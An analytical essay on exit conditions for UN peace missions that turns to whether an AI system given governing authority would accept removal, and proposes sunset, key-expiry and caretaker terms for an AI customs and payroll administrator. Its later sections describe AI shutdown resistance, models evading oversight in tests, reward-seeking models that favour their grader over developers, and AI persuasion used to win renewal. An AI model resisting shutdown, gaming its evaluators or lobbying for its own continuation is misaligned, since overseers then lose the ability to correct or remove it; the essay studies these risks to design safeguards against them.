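Suppose a mission can leave only when a country has met ten conditions, each of which is 80 percent likely. If the conditions are independent, so that meeting one doesn't make meeting the others more or less likely, the chance of meeting all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Each condition would have to be 93 percent likely to give the mission an even chance of leaving. With 46 independent indicators, the number Haiti had, the chance at 80 percent each is about one in 29,000.

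Real conditions usually depend on each other. If, for example, three quarters of post-war countries reach a firm political settlement, each condition might be 95 percent likely in those countries and 35 percent likely in the rest. The average for any one condition is still 80 percent, but the chance of meeting all ten rises to about 45 percent because the successes cluster in the same countries. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 80 percent, but the Council would then learn as much from checking one condition as from checking all ten.

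Conditions can also conflict, which lowers the chance of meeting them all below 11 percent. Clinton's list for Bosnia included both refugee returns and a lasting ceasefire, but families returning to a village that another group now held could provoke violence.

Aloyo and Swenson (2023), in *Ethical exit*, count seven exit benchmarks in the UN's 2008 doctrine, including basic services across the whole country, respect for women's and minority rights, and the return or resettlement of everyone the conflict displaced. If each benchmark had an independent 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all seven would be 21 percent. Even 21 percent is generous, since Aloyo and Swenson conclude that the list exceeds the capacity of every mission and that nearly all states fall short of it. One Council member told Day that every benchmark was crucial for a successful exit, but that "most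 of them will be unfinished when the mission leaves".

### Blame and the yearly renewal

Countries miss conditions because the list is long, but the Council could still decide that a country had done enough. Fear of blame makes that decision harder, because if a government votes to end a mission and war follows, the connection is easy to see. Extending the mission for another year costs less than a war and attracts less attention.

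In a simplified example, a government decides each year whether to keep a mission. If the mission leaves, there is a 20 percent chance that the country collapses and the government suffers 100 points of political damage, so the expected loss from leaving is 20 points. Keeping the mission another year takes money and attention worth 5 points. The country never collapses while the mission is there, and the risk of collapse after departure stays the same.

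| When the mission leaves | Cost of renewals | Expected cost of leaving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| After 1 renewal | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| After 4 renewals | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| After 10 renewals | 50 | 20 | 70 |

A minister who expects only one more year in office compares the cost of renewing the mission for a year, 5, with the cost of leaving, 20, and renews. The next minister faces the same numbers and also renews. After four years the renewals have cost as much as the departure they postponed, and leaving is still just as risky.

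A government that planned further ahead would renew only if it expected the risk to fall. The extra year lowers its score by 5 points, so renewing is worthwhile if it brings the chance of collapse below 15 percent. But this government could also renew forever if officials expected such a fall every year, perhaps because an election or a new police academy was coming, and it never happened.

Elections at home can shorten a leader's horizon in the same way. The Atlantic Council's *Withdrawal Deadlines in War* (2020) covers American deadlines in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. President Richard Nixon set an internal deadline in Vietnam, and the paper lists preventing a South Vietnamese collapse before his re-election among his aims.

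The model fits Bosnia better than Lebanon. It seems to conflict with Aloyo and Swenson, who write that pressure to shrink and end missions is much more common than pressure to extend them. Both can be true if some governments bear the cost and others bear the blame. A government that pays a large share and thinks a mission useless may put the cost of another year above 20 points.

The yearly burden of a mission can also grow over time. Aloyo and Swenson cite the political scientist David Edelstein's "duration dilemma", in which popular resentment forces a choice between leaving too soon and staying while increasingly unwelcome. In Congo, crowds were attacking UN bases 23 years after the peacekeepers arrived.

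### Promises that are costly to keep

A government may intend to keep its exit promise and still have good reason to break it later. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

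In one example, a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people build houses anyway, protecting them becomes the sensible policy. People foresee this, so they build despite the announcement.

Clinton's second deadline for withdrawing American troops from Bosnia, June 1998, had the same weakness. It gave local leaders a reason to make the peace work without foreign troops. But if they had not done so by then, leaving would risk another war and Clinton would want to stay, so leaders who foresaw this in 1996 had little reason to hurry.

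A promise to stay until the work is done is no safer than a fixed deadline. It is meant to convince an armed group that waiting is pointless, but the longer the group holds out, the more the intervening states want to leave. Less than three years after Trump adopted a conditions-based policy in Afghanistan, he agreed to withdraw by a set date.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can make promises believable by giving up the ability to break them. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy expects it to fight. The threat from Croatia's army made the UN's departure date in Eastern Slavonia believable in a similar way. The threat of a veto protects the end date in Lebanon and the open-ended mandate in Kosovo in the same way.

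These arrangements commit a mission to leave on a set date or to stay indefinitely, whatever happens in the country. No UN mission in the table had a clause ending its mandate once an independent judge found the benchmarks met, which would have tied its exit to conditions. How well such commitments work is also uncertain, because the Atlantic Council report found few comparative studies of withdrawal timetables.

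### Parties that gain from delay, and countries that depend on the mission

Some of those who must meet the exit conditions would lose by doing so. The leaders of Republika Srpska would have to give up their claim to state property, and Hamas its weapons. Chen (2025), in *Managing Peace Operations*, finds a similar problem where peacekeepers help a government extend its authority during a war. Their protection gives the government less reason to negotiate with its opponents, so the war continues and the mission cannot easily leave. Mali's rulers expelled the peacekeepers anyway, but they had Russian fighters to help replace them.

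Unclear conditions give these parties more leeway. Campbell and Matanock's *Weapons of the Weak State* treats the agreements between the UN and host governments as incomplete contracts, which leave some matters for later negotiation. Whoever holds what economists call the residual rights of control decides those matters. In most missions this is the host government, because it is sovereign over the territory. It can use permits and other routine procedures to influence where the mission works, whom it hires and when it leaves. Transitional administrations are the exception, because the outside body holds these rights. Yet Bosnia's High Representative has faced obstruction despite having wide powers.

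Even a government that wants the mission to go may rely on it. In Liberia, the UN mission helped run the 2017 election a few months before it closed, and one official told Day that this made the UN "ramp up and ramp down at the same time". In eastern Congo, hundreds of UN staff worked in a network that collected warnings of attacks on civilians, and the network's reach shrank as the mission closed bases.

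Dependence also makes conditions hard to test. If a district is quiet while peacekeepers patrol it, the Council cannot tell whether the local police could keep it quiet alone. Withdrawing the patrols would show this but put residents at risk. Waiting for better evidence may not help, because a government that can use UN helicopters has less reason to buy its own.

### Interested judges and distorted measures

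The people who report on progress often have a stake in what they report. Some, like Bosnia's High Representative, assess whether their own office should close. A mission with a fixed closing date has an incentive to report success, and governments may play down risks to attract donors. A Council expert told Day that reports on Haiti often had more to do with presenting the mission's work well than with describing trends in the country.

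Chen, who used to work for the UN, adds that its departments censor themselves to protect their reputation and their belief in their own work. Internal reviews therefore tend to recommend small improvements or ask more of member states, while outside panels are freer to criticise. Neither Day nor Chen compares a large set of UN reports with independent data, so the size of the bias is unknown.

An outside reviewer can help plan a mission's exit. In 2018 the Security Council wanted a frank review of its mission in Guinea-Bissau, and João Honwana, a former UN director, recommended withdrawing in three phases linked to elections. The Council copied much of the review into its resolution, but Honwana could not make the Council delay the closure when security later deteriorated.

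Using a number to make decisions can change what it measures, even if the number was chosen to avoid relying on biased judges. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is meant to monitor. He described a school programme in Texarkana, in the United States, where contractors earned more if pupils' test scores rose, so they taught pupils the answers to test questions.

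Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it to control something. This can happen even if nobody cheats. Countries with enough police may usually be safer because they also have working courts, honest commanders and money for fuel. If a mission recruits officers to reach a target, the number of police rises, but the courts, commanders and funding may not improve.

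Haiti's graduation of police without firearms fits Goodhart's point. The sudden fall in recorded homicides there looks more like the corruption Campbell described, but nobody established that officials had altered the figures to meet the target. The Global Observatory argues that no "hard" indicator can measure a consolidated peace, at least in the short term. Missions are less likely to be misled if they use several measures from different sources, including some data from people whose jobs do not depend on the result.

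### Conditions that change to suit the decision

Governments that have decided to act can change the conditions, as they did with the benchmarks in Darfur and the standards in Kosovo. One UN expert told Day that for some people benchmarks are "just speed bumps on the way to exit".

Dates can change too, and a change can keep a mission in place as well as end it. Day recounts that the Council set a firm final date for its mission in Angola in 1996, then postponed the withdrawal because the peace process had stalled.

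### Leaving too soon

The mechanisms that prolong missions cannot by themselves explain early exits, which have sometimes done far more harm than long missions. The UN force in Rwanda had an authorised strength of 2,548. Aloyo and Swenson write that extremists in the government killed ten Belgian peacekeepers at the start of the genocide in April 1994 because they expected this to make the UN withdraw most of its troops. The Council voted to cut the force to 270, although 503 stayed, and the genocide killed about 800,000 people.

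Cyprus is at the other extreme. A UN force has been deployed there since 1964, though Aloyo and Swenson report that the conflict has caused almost no deaths since 1974. They propose that the peacekeepers leave if local experts find that people no longer need their protection.

In both countries, the Council could act regardless of any exit condition. It could leave Rwanda while the danger was growing, and it can renew the Cyprus force without showing that anyone would be hurt if the troops left. Fear of blame and a lack of agreement on closure tend to prolong missions, while casualties, unpaid bills, an expiring mandate or a hostile host government tend to end them. The outcome depends on which pressures are stronger at the time. An exit condition can prevent the Council from leaving too early or staying too long only if it changes what decision-makers would otherwise do.

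The table partly supports this explanation. The international offices in Bosnia and Kosovo continue by default and are still open, while every UN mission that closed had a mandate that could lapse. But the UN forces in Cyprus and on the Golan Heights have lasted for decades even though their mandates also need regular renewal. Binding the Council would not have fully solved the problem in Rwanda, because Belgium withdrew its soldiers after the killings and someone would have had to replace them.

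Aloyo and Swenson propose a stricter test, under which peacekeepers may stay only while there is a good chance that some innocent people will need their protection from violence within roughly the next year. Peacekeepers must also do more good than harm and be acceptable to the people they protect. If they fail on either count, they should try to correct the problem before leaving. The one-year limit is meant to stop governments from using a vague danger as a permanent excuse. It may not work, because the year starts again at each renewal, and a fragile country will nearly always have someone whom peacekeepers might protect.

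### Is flexibility a fault?

Nobody writing a mandate can foresee an epidemic, a coup or a new rebellion. If the Council had kept strictly to its timetable in Liberia, it would have withdrawn troops during the Ebola outbreak. Security concerns changed transition timelines in both Congo and Somalia in 2024 (SIPRI 2025). Strict conditions can also do harm, as Eide argued when he advised against making Kosovo wait longer for talks. Guterres's 2026 review recommends both clear end states and continuous adaptation of mandates, as the Institute for Security Studies notes.

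These are good reasons to let conditions change, but they do not justify every change. The Council paused the Liberian withdrawal because of an event in Liberia. In Darfur, the benchmarks lost their influence even though civilians were no safer. A fair test is whether those revising a condition can point to something that has changed in the country, and whether they would have accepted the same reasoning for the opposite decision.

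The Council could keep its flexibility and still make such changes harder to disguise. Day suggests giving each withdrawal an expected date and a few minimum conditions, and allowing the Council to suspend or delay the date if the country misses them. If each condition had an independent 80 percent chance of being met, all three in a set of three would be met about half the time, compared with 11 percent for all ten in a set of ten. The Council would still consider wider benchmarks, but missing them would not block the exit. Another of Day's options is to set deadlines only for the early phases and let the final withdrawal depend on conditions. He warns, however, that even an "anticipated" date tends to dominate the whole process.

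The Council could still override these rules with a later resolution, but it would have to do so openly and explain why the mission was leaving before the country had met the minimum. Having to explain this would put more pressure on Council members than on a host government that wants the mission to leave.

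## Whether an AI system in office would accept removal

Every UN mission that lost its mandate has withdrawn, even when its supporters thought it was leaving too soon. A government might instead give authority to an AI system. There is little experience of removing one from office, and some theoretical work suggests that it could be difficult.

### What AI office-holders can decide

An AI system holds delegated governing authority if its decisions take effect without a person approving each one. It might stop a benefit payment, grant a building permit, award a contract or send out a police patrol. A system that drafts recommendations for an official has only an advisory role, though the difference is small if the official approves every recommendation.

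As with a Security Council mandate, much depends on what happens when nobody acts. Suppose a system produces 1,000 permit decisions a day and officials have time to read 100. If each decision needs approval, the other 900 applicants wait, but if decisions take effect unless an official objects, the other 900 take effect unread.

Governments have already delegated decisions to much simpler software. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a program called MiDAS find claimants guilty of fraud without human review. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these findings and concluded that 93 percent were wrong. Officials took almost two years to stop the program, even though nothing in the software prevented them from stopping it sooner.

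The best-known AI office-holder has had less power than MiDAS. On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an avatar called Diella as minister for artificial intelligence, responsible for overseeing public procurement, according to EUISS (2025), the EU's security research institute. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's online portal. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini 2025) reports that a week after the appointment the avatar gave a speech arguing that the constitution does not mention "flesh or blood". But DW reports that Rama holds direct responsibility for the virtual minister, so Diella has no independent powers it could refuse to give up.

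Rama promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Five months later, Diella was technically still a chatbot, and an IT expert saw no public evidence that it made decisions on its own, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu 2026). Rama describes a more ambitious plan in the Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, under which the system would collect companies' data from more than 40 public registries and evaluate their bids. Anyone who objected could have the process reviewed by hand.

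In November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building that system and that Diella was still being prepared for it. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, humans will still make the decisions. The same month, 24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi* (2026) reported that Rama's aim was procurement run entirely by AI. Both statements could be true if the software did everything except sign, but then the human decision would matter only if the signatory checked the software's work. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement in the autumn of next year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

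Albania is adding more assistants in the meantime. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reports that a second one for procurement, Gjoni, is due soon. The government also expected 83 others to be working for members of parliament by the end of 2026. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* lists their tasks, which are advisory and include transcribing sessions and suggesting responses in debates.

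Other governments have made similar appointments. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet in January 2026. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave a system called SKAI a vote on its board, where the human members can outvote it. None of these systems has authority comparable to that of the UN administration in Eastern Slavonia.

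Diella's first year also showed how much such a system depends on the people who run it. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed it of rigging tenders for a criminal group. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that none of the accused had been indicted by August, and that the development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders. If Diella ever evaluates bids, officials with an interest in the result might be able to alter the system or switch it off.

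### How an AI differs from a mission of people

Several of the pressures that end missions arise because the people in them come from other countries. Peacekeepers finish their tours, governments recall their battalions, and the UN runs out of money to pay them. An AI system has no home country to return to and no staff rotation to give its overseers a natural moment to reconsider. The nearest equivalent to a government recalling its troops may be a supplier withdrawing the model.

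Keeping an AI system in office also places little burden on a government. In the earlier example of political blame, another year of the mission counted 5 points against renewal, so a far-sighted government renewed only if it expected the risk of collapse to fall from 20 percent to below 15. If another year of an AI system counts only 0.1 points against renewal, the government will renew whenever it expects even a slight fall in the risk, to below 19.9 percent.

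An AI system's speed increases the harm done before an error is corrected. An official who misreads a rule may wrongly refuse a few dozen permits before a monthly review, whereas an AI system making the same error could refuse tens of thousands. Copies also complicate removal, because switching off one copy of a model may leave others running in other ministries, whereas dismissing Bosnia's High Representative removes one person. However, a government that switches off a system by mistake can restart it unchanged, which the UN cannot do with a battalion it has sent home.

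Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence of how an AI system will behave in office, because the system may have encountered the benchmarks in its training data or may detect signs that someone is testing it.

### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, considers an agent that always chooses the action it expects to achieve most of its goal. Such an agent could resist being switched off even if it had no fear of death. If its goal is to cut the cost of public contracts, for example, disabling the off switch lets it keep running and cut more. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its operators' attempts to correct or stop it despite this incentive. This includes not deceiving the operators and keeping the shutdown mechanism working, even in new systems it builds.

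Designers can reward an agent for being shut down, but its incentives depend on the size of the reward. An agent that expects to score 100 if it continues and 0 if its operators stop it has a reason to resist. If shutdown scores 120, the agent has a reason to provoke a shutdown, perhaps by alarming the operators. If shutdown scores exactly 100, the agent gains nothing by interfering either way, but it also has no reason to give up even one point to repair a broken switch. Soares and colleagues examined this method, called utility indifference, and concluded that no proposal they knew of met all their requirements.

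Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The machine in their model tries to do what a human values but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it intends and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose a procurement system is deciding whether to cancel a contract, and it estimates a probability of 0.6 that cancelling is worth +10 to the public and 0.4 that it is worth -20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 20 = -2. Dropping the idea is worth 0. A well-informed human would allow the cancellation if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. By its own estimate, the system therefore does best if it leaves the human able to stop it.

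This incentive weakens as the machine becomes more confident, and it can reverse if the human sometimes makes the wrong choice. The last column is for a human who makes the right choice only 80 percent of the time.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Human decides, always correctly | Human decides, correctly 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | -2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
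| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

If the human is always right, deferring is never worse than acting alone, but its advantage falls from 8 points when the machine's confidence is 60 percent to 0.2 at 99 percent and zero at 100 percent. At 99 percent, acting alone is better if the delay from deferring reduces the payoff by more than 0.2 points, which matters for a fast system with slow overseers. If the human is right 80 percent of the time, the machine does better by acting alone once its confidence passes about 89 percent.

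The machine's confidence may be unjustified. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018), which studies a family of models that includes this game, shows that a machine with mistaken assumptions about human values may ignore an order to shut down. The machine's acceptance of shutdown in the game also depends on it treating the human's choice as evidence of what is valuable. A system with a fixed goal, such as processing as many contracts as possible, would learn nothing relevant from the order.

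The game has one human, but a government has many officials with interests of their own. If a minister under investigation for rigging tenders orders a system that scores bids honestly to stop, the order is poor evidence that the public would be better off without the system. A system that ignored the order might protect public money in that case, but it would be deciding for itself which orders count, and honest officials could no longer rely on the switch.

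The philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for a solution that does not require the machine to be uncertain about values. *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves that agents which satisfy some ordinary-looking conditions of rational choice will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown, even when they must sacrifice something they value, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. Thornley proposes dropping one of these conditions, that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent would still rank outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, so it would do useful work, but it would have no preference between running for one year and running for three.

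Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one offers an extra dollar a year, but someone who cannot rank working as a nurse against working as a pilot will probably still be unable to if one job offers a dollar more. Similarly, Thornley's agent would not give anything up to stay in office, because some extra benefit from staying would not make it prefer three years in office to one.

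In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. An agent received less reward for a run if it had often chosen that run length before. The agents learned to vary the length roughly at random while still collecting coins effectively. Training can therefore produce this pattern in a simple setting, but a system that runs a ministry would have to keep it in situations its designers had not foreseen.

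### What current models do

Today's large models have no single written goal, so the theory describes pressures that training might create and does not predict how a particular model will behave. In tests, models from several developers have sometimes evaded oversight or interfered with attempts to shut them down.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) examines a related risk. The study is by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's output and training strengthens whatever scored well. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader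 would reward.

Exit benchmarks would also act as a grader for an AI system in office. Haiti's justice mission met targets for court inspections while gang violence rose, and a system trained to please its grader might widen that gap by looking for whatever the reviewers count. The versions in the study had no safety training, so released models may behave differently. The study did not test whether the versions it examined would resist shutdown. A model that seeks its grader's approval might accept removal readily if it expected the grader to reward that. Its acceptance would then depend on its beliefs about the grader, which officials would find hard to check.

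### When nobody can take over

An AI system could obey every order and still be very hard to remove. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of whole societies without any AI system disobeying them. In its account, governments serve people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and staff the army and civil service. A government that gets its revenue and administration from AI systems needs its citizens less and has less reason to listen to them. Each replacement of people with AI can look sensible, and those who hold back risk losing out to competitors. Companies that profit from the change can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up further replacement.

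The same process can happen in one office. Suppose 200 clerks handle 1,000 benefit claims a day, and an AI system gradually replaces all but 20 of them. If the government switches the system off, the remaining clerks can handle only 100 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 900 a day and reaches 18,000 after 20 working days. The off switch still works, but a minister who knows about the backlog will hesitate to use it. Countries came to depend on peacekeepers too, but those missions rarely replaced the whole civil service, and their budgets gave someone a reason to ask when they would end.

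Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to keep control of AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how organisations worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and think that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, and argue that even a very capable system can do little harm if people limit its access, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other machines.

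Albania's experience fits their view that adoption is slow. More than a year after Diella's appointment, the government was only about to start building the procurement system. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires each step to be hard to reverse, not fast, and a slow change may make it easier for a government to let its clerks retire without replacing them. Supervision helps only if the supervisors have time to check decisions and still know how to make them. However, governments can choose to keep trained staff, as armies keep reserves in peacetime, and the argument does not show that they will all fail to do so.

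Developers are also writing rules that tell their models to accept human oversight. Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the company published it in September. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the models may disagree openly with their overseers but should not undermine legitimate oversight. A government can test a system against such rules and hold the supplier to them. The rules do not guarantee that training will produce the behaviour, and a government that removes a system would still have to replace any clerks who have left.

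If a host government and the Security Council both had authority over an AI administrator, they could disagree about removing it, as Chad's government and the Council disagreed about withdrawing the UN mission there. A rule to accept shutdown would not settle which one the AI should obey.

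## Exit terms for an AI system with governing authority

A mandate can settle in advance which authority an AI administrator should obey. For example, two authorities might both have to agree to start or extend the mandate, while either could end it alone. This rule favours removal, so it is safe only if people can take over the work at short notice.

Suppose a province emerges from a civil war with 40,000 public employees, a wage bill of $12 million a month and customs revenue of $15 million a month. Its elected assembly and an international mission give an AI system authority over customs and the public payroll for 24 months. The system sets duties, releases goods and pays wages without a person approving each decision. These figures are illustrative. Some of the terms below adapt published ideas and the rest are new. No published proposal combines them.

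| Term | Setting in the example | Failure it answers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority and access expire | 24 months, with one extension of up to 12; access keys last a month unless three of five officials renew them | Authority that continues because nobody decides | Published idea, invented numbers |
| Outside measurement | The assembly appoints an audit body, and donors pay for it | A system or its supplier grading its own work | Construction based on the UN missions |
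| Human staff and practice | At least 150 trained staff, who work without the AI for five working days each quarter | Nobody able to take over | Construction |
| Staged return | Payroll at month 12, customs at months 18 and 21 | An untested handover on the last day | Construction based on the UN missions |
| Removal without reasons | A simple majority of the assembly | Exit conditions that one side can block | Construction |
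| Caretaker plan | Named officials take over at once, with a month's wages in reserve | A removal too harmful to use | Construction |
| No campaigning | The AI and its supplier may not argue for renewal | An office-holder that out-argues its overseers | Construction based on published experiments |

Customs and payroll suit such a trial better than many other government tasks. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how communities could govern AI agents, favours cases where mistakes are reversible and outsiders can confirm the results. It rates public-service delivery as a medium fit. A late wage can be paid the next week and a trader can get a refund, but a delay to medicines at the border may do permanent harm.

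Some powers stay with people throughout. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that governments cannot legitimately delegate decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercion or have irreversible consequences, however capable the system is. In the example, only human officials may seize cargo, arrest a smuggler or remove someone from the payroll. *Mandato* (2026) offers a way to enforce such limits in software. Each permission allows an action automatically, requires a person to confirm it, or forbids it, and can also cap total payments. The province might let the system pay wages automatically up to $12.6 million a month, 5 percent above the normal bill, but require a person to confirm every new name on the payroll.

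### Authority that expires

The customs system's legal authority ends after 24 months, but the digital keys that let it move money or release cargo expire every month. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes an expiry time for every permission an AI agent holds. An agent that passes a permission to another agent can shorten that time but not extend it, so the customs system could not prolong its access by delegating to a copy of itself. To keep its authority for long, an agent needs repeated renewals, each of which leaves a record.

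Expiry also has to work without the AI's cooperation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that no responsible public official could authorise an AI agent that may act unpredictably without measures that limit its authority and allow people to revoke it. In the example, the province's bank and border posts check the keys themselves and reject any instruction sent with an expired one. This protects against a system that keeps issuing orders after its keys expire, but not against one that can break into the bank's computers. Blycha and colleagues describe a lawsuit, filed in November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, in which California alleges that the company developed and tested highly capable models without the necessary safeguards.

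The 24-month limit is a sunset clause. Kouroutakis (2020) argues in *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses in Relation to Constitutional Authority* that when one body transfers authority to another, such a clause sets a timetable that everyone knows and provides an occasion to review how the recipient has used that authority. A condition would be less predictable than a date. In *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses*, Gangur (2025) imagines a law that expires once it is no longer in the public interest, and points out that it is unclear who would declare this. A mandate that lasted "until the province is ready" would have the same problem. The example therefore uses a date for the exit and conditions only for the steps before it.

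Temporary rules can make planning harder, but *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Ranchordás, 2015) argues that some temporary uncertainty may be needed for laws to keep up with society. Employees and traders in the province mostly need to know that wages will arrive and goods will move, and they can be assured of this without knowing whether an AI system will still be in charge next year.

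A sunset clause can also make power easier to grant. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes the argument that such clauses help laws pass by encouraging compromise between parties. An assembly that would refuse an AI administrator a ten-year term might accept one for two years and then keep renewing it. If each two-year renewal had an independent 95 percent chance of passing, the system would have a 60 percent chance of still being in office after ten renewals and 20 years. The limit of one extension is meant to prevent this.

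*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) takes the concern much further, arguing that AI systems as capable as people could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years. Human officials die, and their successors often want something else, whereas an institution run by AI could keep exact copies of its goals, check them against each other and correct any that had changed. The risk would come from many offices, including armies and police forces, losing the ability to change course together, since one province's customs office could not lock in a society's future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that the danger lies in permanently losing ways to revise an AI system's authority, not in delegation itself.

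### Measurement, staff and cost

The audit body surveys employees and traders instead of relying on the AI's records. Sample targets are that 95 percent of employees receive full pay within three days of payday, half of all consignments clear customs within 24 hours, and fewer than 10 percent of traders report paying a bribe. The body also compares the province's import figures with its neighbours' figures for exports to the province, since a large gap suggests smuggling or false declarations.

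Trade usually recovers after a war, so good figures would not show that the AI caused the improvement. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, warns that poor design often makes it unclear whether a legal experiment produced the results attributed to it. The province therefore measures conditions before the mandate begins and leaves one of its four border posts under human management throughout. Four posts are too few for a firm conclusion, but a large difference between the human-managed post and the other three would be informative.

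The findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) notes that an advisory panel cannot correct a system if its findings never reach the people who control contracts and deployment. In the example, the audit body reports directly to the assembly, which must reply publicly within 30 days.

For five working days each quarter, including a payday, the AI is disconnected and the 150 staff run customs and payroll without it. They must meet the same 95 percent target for wages but have 48 hours instead of 24 to clear goods.

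| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 150 staff at $6,000 each | $900,000 |
| Four surveys of 2,000 people at $40 an interview | $320,000 |
| Auditors | $200,000 |
| Slower trade on 20 practice days, at $15,000 a day | $300,000 |
| Interest forgone on a $12 million wage reserve, at 4 percent | $480,000 |
| Total | $2.2 million |

This is 1.2 percent of the $180 million customs collects each year. If the AI raised collections by 10 percent, or $18 million, the province could easily afford the terms. If it raised them by only 1 percent, the terms would cost more than the extra revenue, and the assembly would have little financial reason to delegate.

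Human staff take over payroll at month 12, two border posts at month 18 and the last one at month 21. Each transfer goes ahead on schedule unless the assembly votes to delay it. If fewer than 90 percent of employees receive their pay on time for two months in a row, the assembly may return payroll to the AI for up to 60 days. The 90 percent trigger is below the 95 percent target so that small changes in on-time payment don't move payroll back and forth between staff and the AI. Returning a function to the AI does not postpone the end of the mandate.

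### Keeping the AI out of its own renewal

An AI administrator could argue very effectively for extending its own term. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. In text conversations about British policy issues, the AI systems shifted people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. The debaters shifted it by about 8, although they had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

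The advantage seems to come from the volume of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. An AI held to similar lengths and speeds did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Such limits would leave the customs system about as persuasive as a champion debater. Checking its facts would not be enough either, because the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

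The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again in September, typically ten months after their conversations. But a renewal vote takes place on a single day, so persuasion by the AI in the preceding weeks could still decide it.

The terms therefore forbid the AI and its supplier from contacting voters, assembly members, auditors or the officials who renew the AI's keys about the AI's future. The assembly can send the AI written questions. A human clerk publishes the answers, and critics get the same space to reply. The AI also may not make discretionary changes, such as paying wages early or relaxing inspections, in the 60 days before a vote. The ban on contact would not stop a politician from using another AI system to campaign for extending this one's authority.

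### Deadlock and sudden removal

The five officials who renew the keys each month may not always agree or sign on time. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a form of delegation that is valid only if a set number of people approve it, such as three out of five. If each official had an independent 90 percent chance of signing on time, at least three would sign in 99.1 percent of months, but there would still be an 18 percent chance of missing at least one of the 23 renewals in a 24-month mandate. If all five had to sign, renewal would fail in 41 percent of months. Accidental lapses are therefore likely enough that the caretaker plan has to work from the first month.

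Without such a plan, a lapse could leave 40,000 households without wages, including those of police officers and soldiers who may still have weapons from the war, and goods would pile up at the border. The people harmed would have had no part in the deadlock, and a faction could threaten to let the service collapse unless it got its way.

Under the caretaker plan, the provincial treasurer takes over automatically when the AI's keys expire and keeps that authority until the assembly decides otherwise. Staff repeat the last audited payroll. If 1 percent of jobs change each month and nobody corrects the payroll, about 400 payments would be wrong in the first month and 1,200 in the third. At the border, staff apply a simplified tariff and inspect a random sample of goods.

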